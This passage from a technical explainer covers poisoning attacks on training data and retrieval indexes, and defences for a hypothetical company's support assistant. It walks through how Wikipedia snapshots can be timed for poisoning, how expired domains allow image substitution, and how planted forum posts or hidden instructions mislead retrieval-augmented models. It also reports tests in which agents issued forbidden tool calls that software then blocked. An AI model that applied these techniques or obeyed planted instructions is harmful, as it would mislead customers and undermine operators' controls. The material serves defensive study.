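*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) introduced this attack and called it frontrunning. The paper, which appeared at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2024, is about the data that developers use to train models. Wikipedia doesn't allow crawlers to copy its live site, so developers download snapshots of the whole encyclopedia instead. If a snapshot includes a harmful edit, the edit stays in that snapshot for good, even if an editor reverts it (restores the earlier text) a minute later.

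At the time of the study, the English edition's snapshots started on the 1st and 20th of each month. Several programs ran in parallel, and each copied its share of the articles in order of their ID numbers. The process took nearly a day. But Wikimedia, the organisation that runs Wikipedia, published live progress reports, and the programs' speed barely changed from one snapshot to the next. An article that a program had copied five hours after the start last time would therefore come up about five hours after the start next time:

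$$t_i\approx t_0+(t_{i,\text{prev}}-t_{0,\text{prev}})$$

Here *t*₀ is when the snapshot starts, *t*ᵢ is when the program copies article *i*, and "prev" marks the same times for the previous snapshot.

Snapshots don't record when the program copied each article, so the researchers estimated it from the edit history. The copy was made between the last edit that the snapshot includes and the first one it leaves out. These two edits can be days apart, but each program copied its articles in order, so edits to neighbouring articles narrowed the gap. The researchers' estimates of past copying times were at most 27 minutes off on average, and extrapolating to the next snapshot usually added up to 30 minutes of error. An attacker could therefore place an edit within about an hour of the right moment.

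They then measured how quickly editors revert edits. They identified reverts among all edits between January 2021 and June 2022 by the wording of the edit comments, and assumed that each revert undid the edit just before it. About 32% of reverts came more than an hour after the edit.

An attacker who edits too late misses the snapshot, while one who edits too early gives editors time to revert. Carlini and colleagues calculated the average chance of success over *N* articles if the attacker edits each one at the predicted time *t̂*ᵢ plus an adjustment *a*:

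$$A(a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\big[\hat t_i+a\le t_i^{\text{low}}\big]\,\Big(1-p_{\text{rev}}\big(\hat t_i+a;\,t_i^{\text{high}}\big)\Big)$$

The program copied the article at some time between *t*ᵢˡᵒʷ and *t*ᵢʰⁱᵍʰ, and *p*ᵣₑᵥ is the probability that an editor reverts the edit before *t*ᵢʰⁱᵍʰ. The formula uses the least favourable assumption for the attacker in both places. With the best choice of *a*, the researchers estimate that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English Wikipedia's articles.

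In the same analysis of 35 other language editions, 22 were easier to poison than English. Poisoning rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%. Smaller editions take less time to copy and change less between snapshots, so their snapshot timing is easier to predict.

Carlini and colleagues calculated the 6.5% without making any edits, to avoid harming Wikipedia. They expect that limits on editing speed and bans on network addresses would keep a real attacker from reaching such rates. They also chose *a* with hindsight. On the other hand, they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker who cares about a single article could put the edit back after each revert.

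### From training data to a retrieval index

Poisoning a model's training data takes a lot of text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models with up to 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens. When 0.1% of the training data was poisoned, three of their four attacks still had a measurable effect after safety training. The simplest attack, which makes a model write gibberish when it sees a trigger phrase, needed only 0.001%, which is still a million tokens. An attacker who targets a retrieval index may need only one forum post, so limits on editing speed that would hamper a mass attack on Wikipedia would do little to stop them.

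The attacker also gets more chances, because the invented company updates its index 365 times a year, while Wikipedia's schedule had 24 snapshots a year. But the damage is easier to undo, because the company can delete a harmful passage from its index, while nobody can recall a snapshot that thousands of people have downloaded.

The company doesn't publish its schedule, but that is weak protection because anyone can post something harmless and check when the assistant starts to use it. The 6.5% figure doesn't carry over, since it depends on Wikipedia's editors and on the uncertainty about when a program reaches each article. A forum job that finishes in ten minutes leaves the attacker much less to guess.

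### Wikimedia's new snapshot process

Carlini and colleagues told Wikimedia about the problem, and its researchers acknowledged it. Wikimedia has since changed how it produces snapshots, though apparently for other reasons. In January 2026 it decided to publish files from a new export process and drop the mid-month run, according to a ticket in its public task tracker, *Publish Dumps 2 to dumps.wikimedia.org and provide only monthly dumps* (Wikimedia Phabricator, 2026). The ticket describes the new files as more stable but includes no plan to copy articles in random order or hold edits back.

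The release date is still predictable. According to a reply to *SQL metadata files problem*, a complaint by The Anome, who runs a Wikipedia bot, files that used to come out on the 1st and 20th of each month now come out only on the 1st. An attacker therefore gets 12 chances a year instead of 24, but a planted edit stays in the latest snapshot longer.

It is less clear whether an attacker could still predict the minute when an article is copied. Wikimedia Phabricator's *Daily updated wmf_content.mediawiki_content_current_v1* (2025) describes an internal table with the current text of every page, which Wikimedia updates daily and uses as a step towards the new exports. The timing of that update may now matter more than the order of the articles. However, the old process still produces the widely used file of current articles, so the original prediction method may still work for that file. A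 company that indexes Wikipedia shouldn't assume Wikimedia has fixed the problem.

### Copying at a random time

One remedy that Carlini and colleagues propose is to copy articles in random order over a longer period. If a program copies an article at a random moment in a 24-hour period, and a harmful edit stays up for 2.5 hours, the chance that the copy includes the edit is 2.5/24, or about 10%. They give 2.5 hours as the average time that English Wikipedia takes to detect vandalism, so random order would protect about

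$$1-\frac{2.5}{24}\approx 90\%$$

of articles.

That figure is probably a little too high. Their data also imply that about 10% of reverts take more than a day. Those slow reverts would add at least 2.4 hours to the average, which leaves almost none of it for the other reverts. The calculation also assumes that the attacker doesn't use other accounts to put the edit back. If attempts are independent, an attacker with a 10% chance of success each day has about a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in a week of daily attempts.

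On a small forum, shuffling the order of the posts doesn't help if the update job copies them all within ten minutes, so the company has to randomise the start time instead. If it picks a random time each day, two updates can be almost 48 hours apart, and a useful fix may wait longer than it does now. The change has no other drawback, and it removes the advantage of posting at 1:55, just before the usual start time.

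### Holding new posts back

The other remedy is to make the copy, wait, and apply moderators' corrections before releasing it. Carlini and colleagues estimate that English Wikipedia's editors would revert 90% of bad edits in time, up from 50%, if the window for catching them were lengthened from five minutes to one day. The schedule doesn't need to be secret, because even a perfectly timed edit has to last through the whole holding period.

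At the invented company, the nightly job could work as follows:

1. It copies each new post into a waiting area and records the time.
2. Before each update, it checks every waiting post against the forum. It drops posts that moderators have deleted and applies any corrections they have made.
3. It adds a post to the index once the holding period is over.

The job also has to handle edits by the post's author. Otherwise an attacker could post good advice, wait three days, and replace it with a false fix just before the job indexes it. The simplest rule is that any edit by the author restarts the holding period for the new version.

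Only trusted people's corrections should count during the wait. Carlini and colleagues require this because attackers could otherwise delete or revert good text. Many forums automatically hide a post after several users report it, so an attacker with several accounts could keep a good correction out of the index. The indexing job should therefore ignore automatic hiding until a moderator confirms it, and hold the post in the meantime.

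#### Choosing the length from removal times

The company can use its moderation log to choose the holding period. For each harmful post that moderators removed in the past year, it calculates how long the post stayed up, then works out what share were removed within a day, three days and so on.

Suppose that 180 harmful forum posts a year get past the company's screening, and that moderators would eventually remove 90 of them but never notice the rest. Suppose also that attackers always post just before the nightly job. With invented but plausible removal times, the results would be:

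| Holding period | Removals made in time | Harmful posts indexed per year | When the assistant can use a post from Tuesday afternoon |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 180 | Wednesday morning |
| 1 day | 80% | 108 | Thursday morning |
| 3 days | 92% | 97 | Saturday morning |
| 7 days | 96% | 94 | Wednesday of the following week |

Waiting one day before indexing keeps 72 harmful posts out of the index. Waiting three days keeps out another 11, and waiting seven keeps out only about 4 more. Another 90 harmful posts get through however long the wait is, because nobody notices them. One day is probably the best choice for ordinary subjects here, and three days for subjects where a single bad answer could do serious damage.

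#### Measuring removal times correctly

This measurement can easily go wrong, as recent Wikimedia figures show. In *spike_T426469_revert_window.md*, Wikimedia engineer xcollazo (2026) counted 467 million reverted edits across all Wikimedia wikis, in data up to March 2026. Only 55% of the reverts came within 48 hours of the edit, and 13% came more than a year later. Taken at face value, these figures would justify a holding period of months.

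But in Wikimedia Phabricator's *Spike*, the ticket where the engineer reported the results, a colleague objected that many of the late reverts weren't real. The software detects edits that restore an earlier version of a page, and it can wrongly count events such as page moves as reverts. In a sample from English Wikipedia, half of the supposed reverts after 48 hours were false positives. When the colleague counted only edits since 2020 that carry a special "reverted" tag, the share reverted within 48 hours rose to 70%, or 78% on the Wikipedias alone. The tag can miss reverts, though, because it seems to reach back only about 15 edits on each page.

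Even a genuine revert doesn't always mean that the edit was bad. Wiktionary editors added links between its language editions, and years later other editors removed them because a new system had made them unnecessary. Similarly, support forum moderators might delete old threads about a version that the company no longer sells. If the company counts those deletions when it measures how quickly harmful posts are removed, its moderators will look much slower than they are.

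It should also leave out ordinary spam, which moderators recognise immediately, because including it makes them look faster at catching false advice than they are. Posts from the last few weeks need separate treatment too, since moderators may still remove some of them. The 78% for the Wikipedias is well below the 90% within one day that Carlini and colleagues report for English. The two analyses cover different languages and years and detect reverts differently, and Carlini and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption about which edit a revert undoes makes reverts look quicker. An operator shouldn't use either figure for its own forum.

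### What the delay costs

With a one-day holding period, the assistant can't use Tuesday's forum post to help a customer who asks on Wednesday morning why her PDF export hangs. She can still find the post on the forum, but the assistant may give her an older answer that no longer works.

In *Stale-Document Poisoning*, Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) measured how much harm an outdated document can do. They collected 317 cases in medicine, law, software and platform policy where official advice had changed, and gave models a document with the old advice. They counted only questions that the model had answered correctly without any document. When given an outdated document, GPT-5.5 changed 74 of 83 correct medical answers to wrong ones.

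Software questions were less affected. When four open models were instructed to follow the document, the rate was 17–35% for software and up to 91% for medicine. This difference may not help the invented company much, since its model probably has no correct answer of its own to counter an old post.

The models also followed up-to-date documents in 97–100% of trials. Holding back a correction can therefore cause wrong answers even without an attacker, so the company should delay only new text from outsiders. Moderators' deletions and staff corrections should take effect immediately, without waiting for the nightly job. If the PDF fix is urgent, a support engineer can test it and publish it as a staff article the same day.

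Staff can also label old passages while a new fix waits. Ahmed and colleagues showed models the same old document with a current date either before or after the advice changed. Changing the date alone made little difference. When the researchers also stated when the advice had stopped applying, a large Qwen model switched to the new answer in all 50 cases, and a large Llama model did so in 47 or 50, depending on the format. Smaller models improved less. At the invented company, a note such as "applies only up to version 12.2" would probably help more than the post's date, and staff can add it before anyone knows the new fix.

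### Pages that change after someone has checked them

A holding period helps catch harmful edits only in the version that people saw during the wait. Some operators approve an outside page once and then let a crawler fetch it again every week. The page or its owner can change long after the approval.

Carlini and colleagues studied this problem in large image datasets, where it is called split-view poisoning because the person who checks the data and the person who downloads it see different content. Many of these datasets contain only captions and web addresses, and each user downloads the images separately. Some of the addresses are on expired domains, so anyone can buy the domain and put up a different image. For $60 a year, an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of the images in either of two datasets with 400 million and 700 million entries. The researchers bought some expired domains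 themselves, returned an error to every request for an image, and logged more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned. They looked for signs of earlier attacks of this kind and found none.

One proposed remedy is to store a cryptographic hash of each item when someone first checks it. The program that downloads the item later computes the hash again and discards the item if the two differ. An attacker can't realistically make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so this check stops the substitution. Six of the datasets now include such hashes, but they only help if the download program compares them. Two older datasets already came with hashes, yet for each of them only one of the six most popular download scripts did so.

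However, hash checks also reject harmless changes. In 2023, the researchers checked a 2018 dataset of 3.3 million images and found that 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. Strict checking would have discarded the other 1.8 million, or 62% of those still available. Websites had probably just resized or recompressed many of these images.

Web pages would have the same problem if the operator hashed the whole file, because an advertisement or a visitor counter changes it on every visit. The operator would do better to hash the plain text that remains after the ingestion program removes menus and other boilerplate. A looser comparison that accepts small changes would be risky. Attackers can design changes to images that such a comparison overlooks, and with text they hardly need to, since adding "not" to an instruction can reverse its meaning.

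The invented company can keep the approved copy of each outside page where the licence allows, because text takes up little space. This is harder for the image datasets, whose creators often can't distribute the images because of their size, copyright or privacy. When a page's hash changes, the assistant keeps using the approved copy while a reviewer looks at the differences. This takes some review time, and the approved copy may go out of date.

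### Content that nobody reads

A holding period helps only if somebody might notice the problem during the wait. Nobody sees the 12,000 passages summarizing resolved tickets before the assistant uses them, for example, so the company could hold them for a month and remove nothing, while delaying useful answers by a month.

Harmful posts can stay up longer in quiet parts of a forum. Carlini and colleagues warn that attackers could target less active Wikipedia articles, or languages with fewer moderators, where reverts take longer. On a hypothetical company's forum, a false fix for PDF export might get fifty replies in a day, while one for a rarely used import function might get none in a year. The forum's average removal time would hide this difference because it would mostly reflect the busy sections.

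The company could therefore require both a delay and a minimum number of readers before it indexes new content. For example, it could release a post after one day only if ten established customers have opened it, and otherwise send it to a reviewer. Page views would be a poor measure because an attacker can generate them. For ticket summaries, the program can send each draft to the support agent who closed the ticket and index it only after the agent confirms the fix. This takes some of the agent's time, but it means at least one person who knows the case reads the summary.

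Readers may also see nothing wrong with a harmful post. Carlini and colleagues point out that an attacker could make small changes over time that seem valid to a human reviewer. A false instruction about backups might appear to work for every customer until one needs to restore a backup months later. By then, any practical holding period would have ended, and the company would have to find the passage and remove it from the index.

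## Limiting what contributed text can do when a question is answered

Some planted text will get past the screening and the holding period and enter the index. The company can still control which five passages the search returns, how the model combines them, and what can happen as a result of the answer.

### Choosing the five passages

#### Keeping staff articles apart

The invented company could put staff articles in one index and outsiders' text in another, search both, and reserve two of the five places for staff articles, instead of ranking all its passages together. An attacker could then fill at most three places, however many posts they planted.

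Reserved places help only if staff have written something relevant. They probably haven't on the morning after a faulty release, so the two best staff passages will be about some other export problem. The search should leave a reserved place empty when nothing in the staff index scores above a set minimum, because irrelevant text doesn't contradict a false fix. Separate indexes also help in an emergency, because the company can remove all outside text from its answers by switching off one search.

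#### Ranking by trust as well as relevance

A softer method multiplies each passage's similarity to the question by a trust weight *λ*, which depends on the passage's source *s*:

$$\text{score}(q,d)=\text{sim}(q,d)\times\lambda(s_d)$$

Suppose staff articles have a weight of 1 and forum posts 0.7, and the passage in fifth place is a staff article with a similarity of 0.66. A forum post then needs a similarity of 0.66/0.7, or about 0.94, to replace it. Few posts, planted or honest, would match that well. A customer's correct post about the PDF bug, with a similarity of 0.82, scores only 0.57 and ranks below a staff article about an older bug. If all the competing passages are forum posts, the weight lowers every score by the same factor and the ranking stays the same.

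*Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon, 2026) tested this formula on 120 health documents, ten of which were false and written to match the test questions. The weights, chosen by hand, ranged from 0.95 for peer-reviewed work down to 0.30 for AI-generated text. The share of relevant documents in the top five rose from 48% to 72%, but the share of false ones fell only from 32% to 28%. Over ten questions, false documents took 14 of the 50 places instead of 16. The number of false documents fell for four questions, stayed the same for four, and rose for two.

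This is a weak result, given that every false document carried a low-trust label. The researchers also note that an attacker who can get a high-trust label avoids the penalty. The company should therefore set the weight using its own records of how the text arrived and which account submitted it, never using anything in the text itself.

Judging a page's trustworthiness by its content or appearance has the same flaw. Mochizuki, Noguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Attack Surfaces in Generative Search Engines through Publisher Attributes*, cite a disinformation campaign that copied the designs of real news outlets on more than 700 fake sites. They prefer to rate publishers by how hard it is for a stranger to publish text through them. When they put political questions to three AI search products, the products that cited few primary sources tended to have few in their search results.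 This suggests that the search results influenced the citations more than the model's selection among them did, which is a reason to apply trust ratings at retrieval.

Some designs adjust trust automatically. *A Decentralized Retrieval Augmented Generation System with Source Reliabilities Secured on Blockchain* (2025) describes a system that updates each source's reliability score from user feedback and uses the score in ranking its documents. This could work for mistakes that users notice quickly. But a customer who follows false advice about backups may click "this helped" months before the backup fails, and an attacker with several accounts can click it too. The company could let user feedback lower a source's weight until someone checks the source, but should require a staff member's approval to raise the weight.

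#### Capping each contributor's share

A cap limits how many of the five passages can come from one account. The program goes down the ranking and skips any passage from an account that has reached the cap. With a cap of one, an attacker who plants five posts from a single account gets one place instead of five. But an attacker with three accounts still gets three of the five places, a majority, and anyone can open three accounts in a few minutes.

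The company can also cap the places given to a group of accounts. For example, all accounts less than 90 days old could share one place, as could all accounts that pay with the same card. The limit on new accounts would exclude useful posts after a bad release, when many of the people reporting the bug have only just registered.

The cap has to count everyone whose words the model receives. In a system like chATLAS, one result from a forum thread can contain posts by several people. A ticket summary should count towards the limit of the customer who opened the ticket. Passages without a known author should together get only one place, since attackers would otherwise prefer whichever route drops the author's name.

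A cap does not make the remaining planted passage less convincing. In the *DenialRAG* tests, one planted passage among 19 genuine ones still changed most of the answers from two small models. Caps are therefore much more useful if the company also prevents one passage from overriding the others when the model writes the answer.

#### Which settings raise exposure

Some ordinary search settings also make poisoning easier or harder. In *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning* (June 2026), Pereira, Maia and colleagues tested all 432 combinations of seven settings on 100 pairs of benchmark questions, then used a regression to estimate each setting's average effect. The table gives these effects in percentage points. The paper reports only the five largest effects on each measure, so the table gives an upper limit for the others.

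| Change | Chance that the search returns planted text | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Search by meaning instead of keywords | −4.0 | −7.3 |
| Search that follows links between related documents, instead of keywords | −17.0 | −14.3 |
| Five passages instead of two | +9.2 | At most 4.4 either way |
| Questions from MS MARCO instead of HotpotQA | −10.3 | At most 4.4 either way |
| A second, clean database | At most 4.0 either way | −4.4 |
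| Planted text in the second database too | At most 4.0 either way | +6.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b instead of Llama 4 Scout as the answering model | None | +16.9 |

The choice of answering model had the largest effect on attack success. The gpt-oss model declined to answer less often than Llama 4 Scout, but it also answered correctly less often. An operator that switches models to reduce unanswered questions should therefore measure attack success again.

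Keyword search did worst, but the test put it at a disadvantage. Each planted text began with a sentence containing the whole question, and keyword search ranks such texts highly. A support assistant still needs keyword search to find error codes, so it is probably better to check whether the keyword half of a combined search is raising the rank of posts that merely repeat the question than to remove it.

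Retrieving more passages gives planted text more chances to appear, but also brings in more genuine text to compete with it. This may be why going from two passages to five clearly raised exposure but had a much smaller effect on attack success. Chunk size and overlap made little difference within the narrow range the researchers tried.

The second database held a copy of the same documents, so the clean version added no new information, but it still helped somewhat by pushing planted text lower in the ranking. When both databases contained planted text, attack success was about 1.8 points higher than with a single poisoned database. If the company indexes both its forum and an outside site that republishes the forum, an attacker who posts on the forum gets the second copy without extra effort.

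These are all averages, and the effect of one setting often depended on another. The largest interaction was between the search method and the set of questions, so the company can't assume a search method that worked on MS MARCO will work on its forum.

### Keeping one passage from deciding the answer

Normally the model reads all five passages together, so an attacker can write in one planted passage that the other four are wrong or out of date. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes RobustRAG, which prevents this by having the model answer from each passage separately. A planted passage can then corrupt only the answer based on it.

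#### How RobustRAG works

The simplest version is for questions with a fixed set of possible answers:

1. The search returns *k* passages as usual.
2. The model answers the question once per passage, seeing only that passage, and says "I don't know" if it contains nothing relevant.
3. A program counts the answers, ignoring every "I don't know", and the most common one wins.

If an attacker gets *k*′ planted passages into the top *k*, they push out the *k*′ lowest-ranked genuine passages and add at most *k*′ votes to any one wrong answer. The correct answer therefore wins whenever its lead among the remaining *k* − *k*′ genuine passages is greater than *k*′, whatever the planted passages contain.

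In the PDF example, the correct fix is to switch off a setting, but the attacker wants the assistant to recommend a plug-in. The table shows how many votes the setting and the plug-in get, in that order, when the attacker plants one, two or three passages.

| Answers from the five genuine passages, best match first | One planted | Two planted | Three planted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting, setting, setting, don't know, setting | 3–1 | 3–2 | 2–3 |
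| Setting, don't know, don't know, don't know, don't know | 1–1 | 1–2 | 1–3 |

In the first row, customers have already discussed the bug, and the method still gives the correct answer with two planted passages. In the second row, it is the day of the release and only one genuine post is relevant, so one planted passage causes a tie and two are enough for the planted answer to win. Even if all the genuine passages agree, the method works only if *k*′ is less than half of *k*, so it tolerates at most two planted passages out of five, or four out of ten.

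RobustRAG assumes a limit on the number of planted passages but does not enforce it. A cap of one passage per account would enforce a limit by allowing an attacker only one planted passage for each account they control. With the cap alone, one persuasive post might be enough to change an answer, but an attacker facing both controls would need three accounts to outvote a well-supported answer.

For a real customer's question, the company doesn't know which passages are genuine, so it can't calculate the guarantee. But replacing one passage changes the lead by at most two votes, so a single planted passage can't have decided a 4–1 vote.

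#### Answers in free text

Most support answers are free text, and "turn off the setting" and "disable it under Preferences" should count as the same answer. Xiang and colleagues offer two ways to combine such answers.

The keyword version extracts keywords and phrases from each separate answer and counts how many answers contain each one. It keeps the keywords and phrases whose counts reach a threshold, sorts them alphabetically, and gives them to the model, without the passages, to write a final answer. Each answer can add only one to a keyword's count, so repeating a keyword in a planted passage does not raise the count further.

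The threshold needs care. With the researchers' settings for short answers, it is

$$\mu=\min(0.2\,n,\;3)$$

where *n* is the number of answers other than "I don't know". With ten such answers, a keyword has to appear in two of them. With five it has to appear in only one, so the name of the attacker's plug-in would reach the final prompt. The company could raise 0.2 to 0.4, but if only two passages were relevant, the threshold would again be below one. Sorting the keywords alphabetically also loses the order of the steps, which could matter a great deal in instructions for restoring a backup.

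The other version combines the answers while the model writes them. For each token, the model calculates probabilities from each passage separately, and the program adds up each candidate's probabilities across the passages. If the token with the highest total leads the next by more than a set margin, the program uses it. Otherwise it uses the token that the model would write without any passages. One planted passage can add at most 1 to any token's total. This version is better for longer answers, but it requires access to the model's token probabilities, which some commercial services don't provide.

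#### What the guarantee costs

Xiang and colleagues tested the method with ten passages, one of them planted. For each question they worked out whether any planted passage could make the answer wrong, so the guarantee also covers attackers who know the defence. The method guaranteed a correct answer to 69–71% of multiple-choice questions, but only 26–38% of questions with short free-text answers.

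Results against particular attacks were much better than the guaranteed minimum. On one set of news questions, with a planted text in the style of *PoisonedRAG*, an ordinary system based on Mistral-7B had 16% accuracy and the keyword version had 72%. The keyword version also reduced the attack success rate from 80% to 15%.

Without an attack, accuracy on short questions mostly stayed within a few points of the ordinary system's. Quality fell more on longer answers. When Mistral-7B wrote short biographies, the keyword version lowered its average score from 78 to 65 out of 100. Putting several passages in each group helps accuracy but leaves fewer groups to vote. If the company grouped its five passages in pairs, it would have three groups and could tolerate only one bad group.

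The keyword version needs six model calls, one for each of the five passages and one for the final answer. The five passage prompts are short and can run at the same time, so responses in the tests took only 1.6 to 3.7 times as long as normal.

In *TrustRAG*, Zhou, Lee and colleagues (2025) later found a larger loss of accuracy when they ran the keyword version on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one document. Accuracy without an attack fell from 78% to 54% with one model and from 71% to 54% with another. One would expect this, because the model never sees two passages together. A customer whose problem depends on both her software version and her operating system might get a worse answer for the same reason.

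The guarantee also applies to one question at a time. Xu and colleagues found that 31 of the 64 attack papers in their survey aim at a broad range of questions or records, compared with 2 of the 56 defence papers. An operator could have a good guarantee on its test questions and still not know how many other questions an attacker can affect.

### Clustering and the model's own knowledge

TrustRAG, a two-stage method from Zhou and colleagues, tries to remove bad passages before giving the model the remaining ones together.

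In the first stage, a program sorts the retrieved passages into two clusters by their embeddings. Like CleanBase, it treats a group of very similar texts as suspicious, but it compares only the retrieved passages. It also measures how many words the passages in a cluster share, to avoid discarding a group that contains one planted passage and several genuine ones.

In the second stage, the model writes down what it learned in training about the question's subject. It compares this with the remaining passages, groups the ones that agree, discards what looks false or irrelevant, and chooses whether to answer from its training or from the passages.

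The table shows the success rates Zhou and colleagues measured for the *PoisonedRAG* attack on Mistral Nemo, a 12-billion-parameter model, with one planted text per question.

| Questions | No defence | First stage only | Both stages | Accuracy with no retrieval at all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 68% | 54% | 13% | 57% |
| Natural Questions | 51% | 40% | 11% | 70% |
| MS MARCO | 43% | 44% | 12% | 70% |

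Clustering alone barely helped, because a single planted text has no similar texts to cluster with. The second stage provided nearly all of the protection and didn't lower the model's accuracy when there was no attack.

This is probably because the model could already answer most of these questions from its training, as the last column shows, so it could check the passages against what it knew. On Natural Questions, it did no better with retrieval than without. The invented company's model would know nothing about a bug that appeared yesterday. It might even reject a correct fix because the fix seems to contradict what it learned about an older version.

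### Hiding the retrieved text from the answering model

Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026), in *Cordon-MAS*, propose that a model that writes answers should never read untrusted text. Their system divides the work between four components, each based on a language model:

- The extractor reads the retrieved documents and turns them into cards, each with one factual claim and its source.
- The auditor compares the cards and rejects risky claims, without seeing the documents.
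- The gate decides whether the remaining claims are sufficient and consistent enough to answer the question.
- The synthesizer writes the answer from the claims that passed.

The auditor gives each claim *c* a risk score:

$$R(c)=I(c)\,\big(1-S(c)\big)$$

*S* is the share of related claims from other documents that agree with the claim, and *I* measures how much the answer would change without it. The auditor rejects any claim with a risk score above 0.65. A false fix with no support and an influence of 0.8 scores 0.8, so the auditor rejects it. But a correct fix that only one customer has posted gets the same score. If three planted posts agree with each other and nothing contradicts them, their support is 1 and their risk score is 0.

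Yu and colleagues compared several defences against planted documents in the style of *Confundo*. They used about 50 questions from each of five collections and retrieved ten documents per question. Another language model judged whether each answer endorsed the false claim.

| Defence | Average attack success rate | Ordinary questions it answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5% | 100% |
| TrustRAG | 26.0% | 73% |
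| Debate between several models | 16.8% | 100% |
| RobustRAG | 14.3% | 100% |
| Cordon-MAS | 2.1% | 60% |

TrustRAG did much worse in Yu and colleagues' tests than in its own paper. The attack was different, and they describe the version they tested as "consensus scoring", which may not include the second stage that provided most of the protection.

Cordon-MAS let far fewer false claims through, but it refused to answer 40% of ordinary questions. The answers it did give were more often correct, so it still answered about 49% of all questions correctly, compared with 53% with no defence. Each question needed three or four model calls and cost 2.8 times as much as normal. The 2.1% figure is also uncertain, because on a collection of scientific claims the rate was 2% in one random sample and 26.5% in another.

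The protection seems to come from the auditor, although the researchers attribute it to the separation between reading and writing. When they removed the auditor but kept the separation, the average attack success rate rose from 6% to 41%. That is higher than the 27.5% for a system with no defence, although the two figures come from different runs. A claim card removes persuasive wording and hidden commands, but it can still carry false advice from a forum post, such as "install this plug-in".

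Attackers who knew how the auditor worked succeeded most often with several documents that supported each other, which got a false claim through the whole system 63% of the time. Five documents that presented the false claim as a recent correction succeeded in 26% of cases on the scientific claims, even after the researchers added a check against the model's own knowledge. The researchers suggest also checking who published a claim. For the invented company, the auditor could count support for a claim as independent only if it came from accounts with different ages and payment records.

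Choosing passages by whether they contradict each other has a similar weakness. *Feedback-Assisted Trust Propagation over Document Relation Graphs for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) describes ReliabilityRAG as looking for contradictions between retrieved documents and keeping the largest set without any. If three planted posts agree with each other and contradict two honest ones, the planted posts form the larger set.

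For most questions, the company would probably do best to use a contributor cap and generate a separate answer from each passage, at least where the answers are short. Refusing 40% of questions would be too much for a general support assistant but might be acceptable for questions about deleting data.

### Limiting the consequences

The remaining controls assume that the model has accepted something it shouldn't have, and limit what happens next.

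#### Marking text as data and restricting tools

The software should put retrieved text in the tool role and label its source, although some of the chatbots that Kaya and colleagues tested still followed commands placed there. Telling the model to look for contradictions and ignore doubtful information is also only a partial solution. When Yu and colleagues tried this, the attack success rate fell from 34% to 24%. In the attacks that still succeeded, the model noted the contradictions in its reasoning but endorsed the false claim anyway.

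Limits in the surrounding software don't depend on the model's judgement. If the assistant has no tool for issuing refunds, a hidden instruction to issue one does nothing. If it needs such a tool, the company can require the customer to confirm the refund on a web page that the model doesn't control. The software can also remove links and images that point to outside websites, which would have removed the link that carried the API key in the Slack demonstration.

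Kearns (2026), in *Why Trust Your Agent?*, tested such limits in an application that writes medical reports from synthetic patient records. The original design gave one AI agent every tool and all the data. The new design divided the job among several agents, each with only the data and tools for its part, and the software blocked calls to any tool not on an agent's list. Kearns ran 40 attack scenarios on five smaller commercial models, hiding instructions in the knowledge base or the patient's record.

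| Aim of the attack | Attempts | Success, original design | Success, new design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use a tool without permission | 25 | 28.0% | 0% |
| Replace the report with other text | 25 | 40.0% | 0% |
| Reveal data or hidden instructions | 70 | 12.9% | 4.3% |
| Change the diagnosis | 80 | 58.8% | 40.0% |

In six of the seven tool attacks that had worked before but now failed, the model still issued the forbidden call, and the software blocked it. These attacks still manipulated the model, but they could no longer do any damage through the tool.

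Changing the diagnosis remained easy and accounted for 32 of the 35 successful attacks on the new design. When the instruction was in the patient's record, the success rate fell only from 76.7% to 73.3%. The difference between the aims is large, but the table can't show how much the tool limits alone contributed, because Kearns sorted the attacks by aim after running them and changed several parts of the design at once.

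A hidden instruction usually makes the assistant do something outside its job, such as call a refund tool or link to a strange website. The company can list the permitted tools and links in advance, and a program can block everything else without understanding the text. These limits don't stop a plausible falsehood, because the assistant can repeat it just by giving advice, which is its job. For example, an assistant with no access to a customer's backups can still tell the customer to delete them.

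More rigorous designs have the same gap. Kearns describes CaMeL, which works out the steps of a task from the user's request and prevents retrieved text from changing them. A forum post then can't make the assistant issue a refund when the user asked about PDF export. The post can still supply the false fix, because the user's request requires the assistant to look for a fix.

#### Showing sources

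Customers can protect themselves somewhat if they know who wrote the advice. The assistant could say that a fix comes from a customer's post and that staff haven't tested it. It could also give the post's date and link to the thread, where others may have posted warnings. This takes little effort if the company already stores provenance.

The software should add the label instead of leaving it to the model, which can cite the wrong passage or leave one out, as Slack AI did. Labeling is easier when the model answers from each passage separately, because the software can then record which passages supported the final answer. Cordon-MAS also keeps the source on every card.

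A label won't help customers who don't read it. A link to the original thread might expose a hidden instruction, because a customer who follows it may notice a strange command in the middle of a post. But a false fix looks like ordinary advice in the thread as well as in the answer, and the link can make it look better supported than it is.

#### Requiring staff-written support

For backups, passwords and payments, the company can require a staff article to support every step in the answer. Otherwise, the assistant says it has no verified answer and passes the customer to a support agent. Unlike a tool limit, this rule also works against falsehoods, because it depends on who vouched for the advice, not how convincing it sounds.

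The extra work for support agents depends on how well staff articles cover these subjects. Suppose customers ask 2,000 questions a day, 100 of them are about backups, passwords or payments, and staff articles answer 70 of those. Support agents then get 30 extra conversations a day. The company can use the list of unanswered questions to decide which articles to write next. Staff articles can still be wrong or out of date, and an attacker who steals an employee's login can write one.

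The company has to check draft answers as well as sort questions by subject, because a planted post could answer a harmless-looking question about PDF export by telling the customer to delete the folder that holds her backups. If a draft tells the customer to delete files, reset an account or send money, the software can look for a staff article with the same step and withhold the answer if it finds none. This check could still miss a destructive step described in harmless words, such as "tidying up" a folder.

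## Testing whether the defences hold

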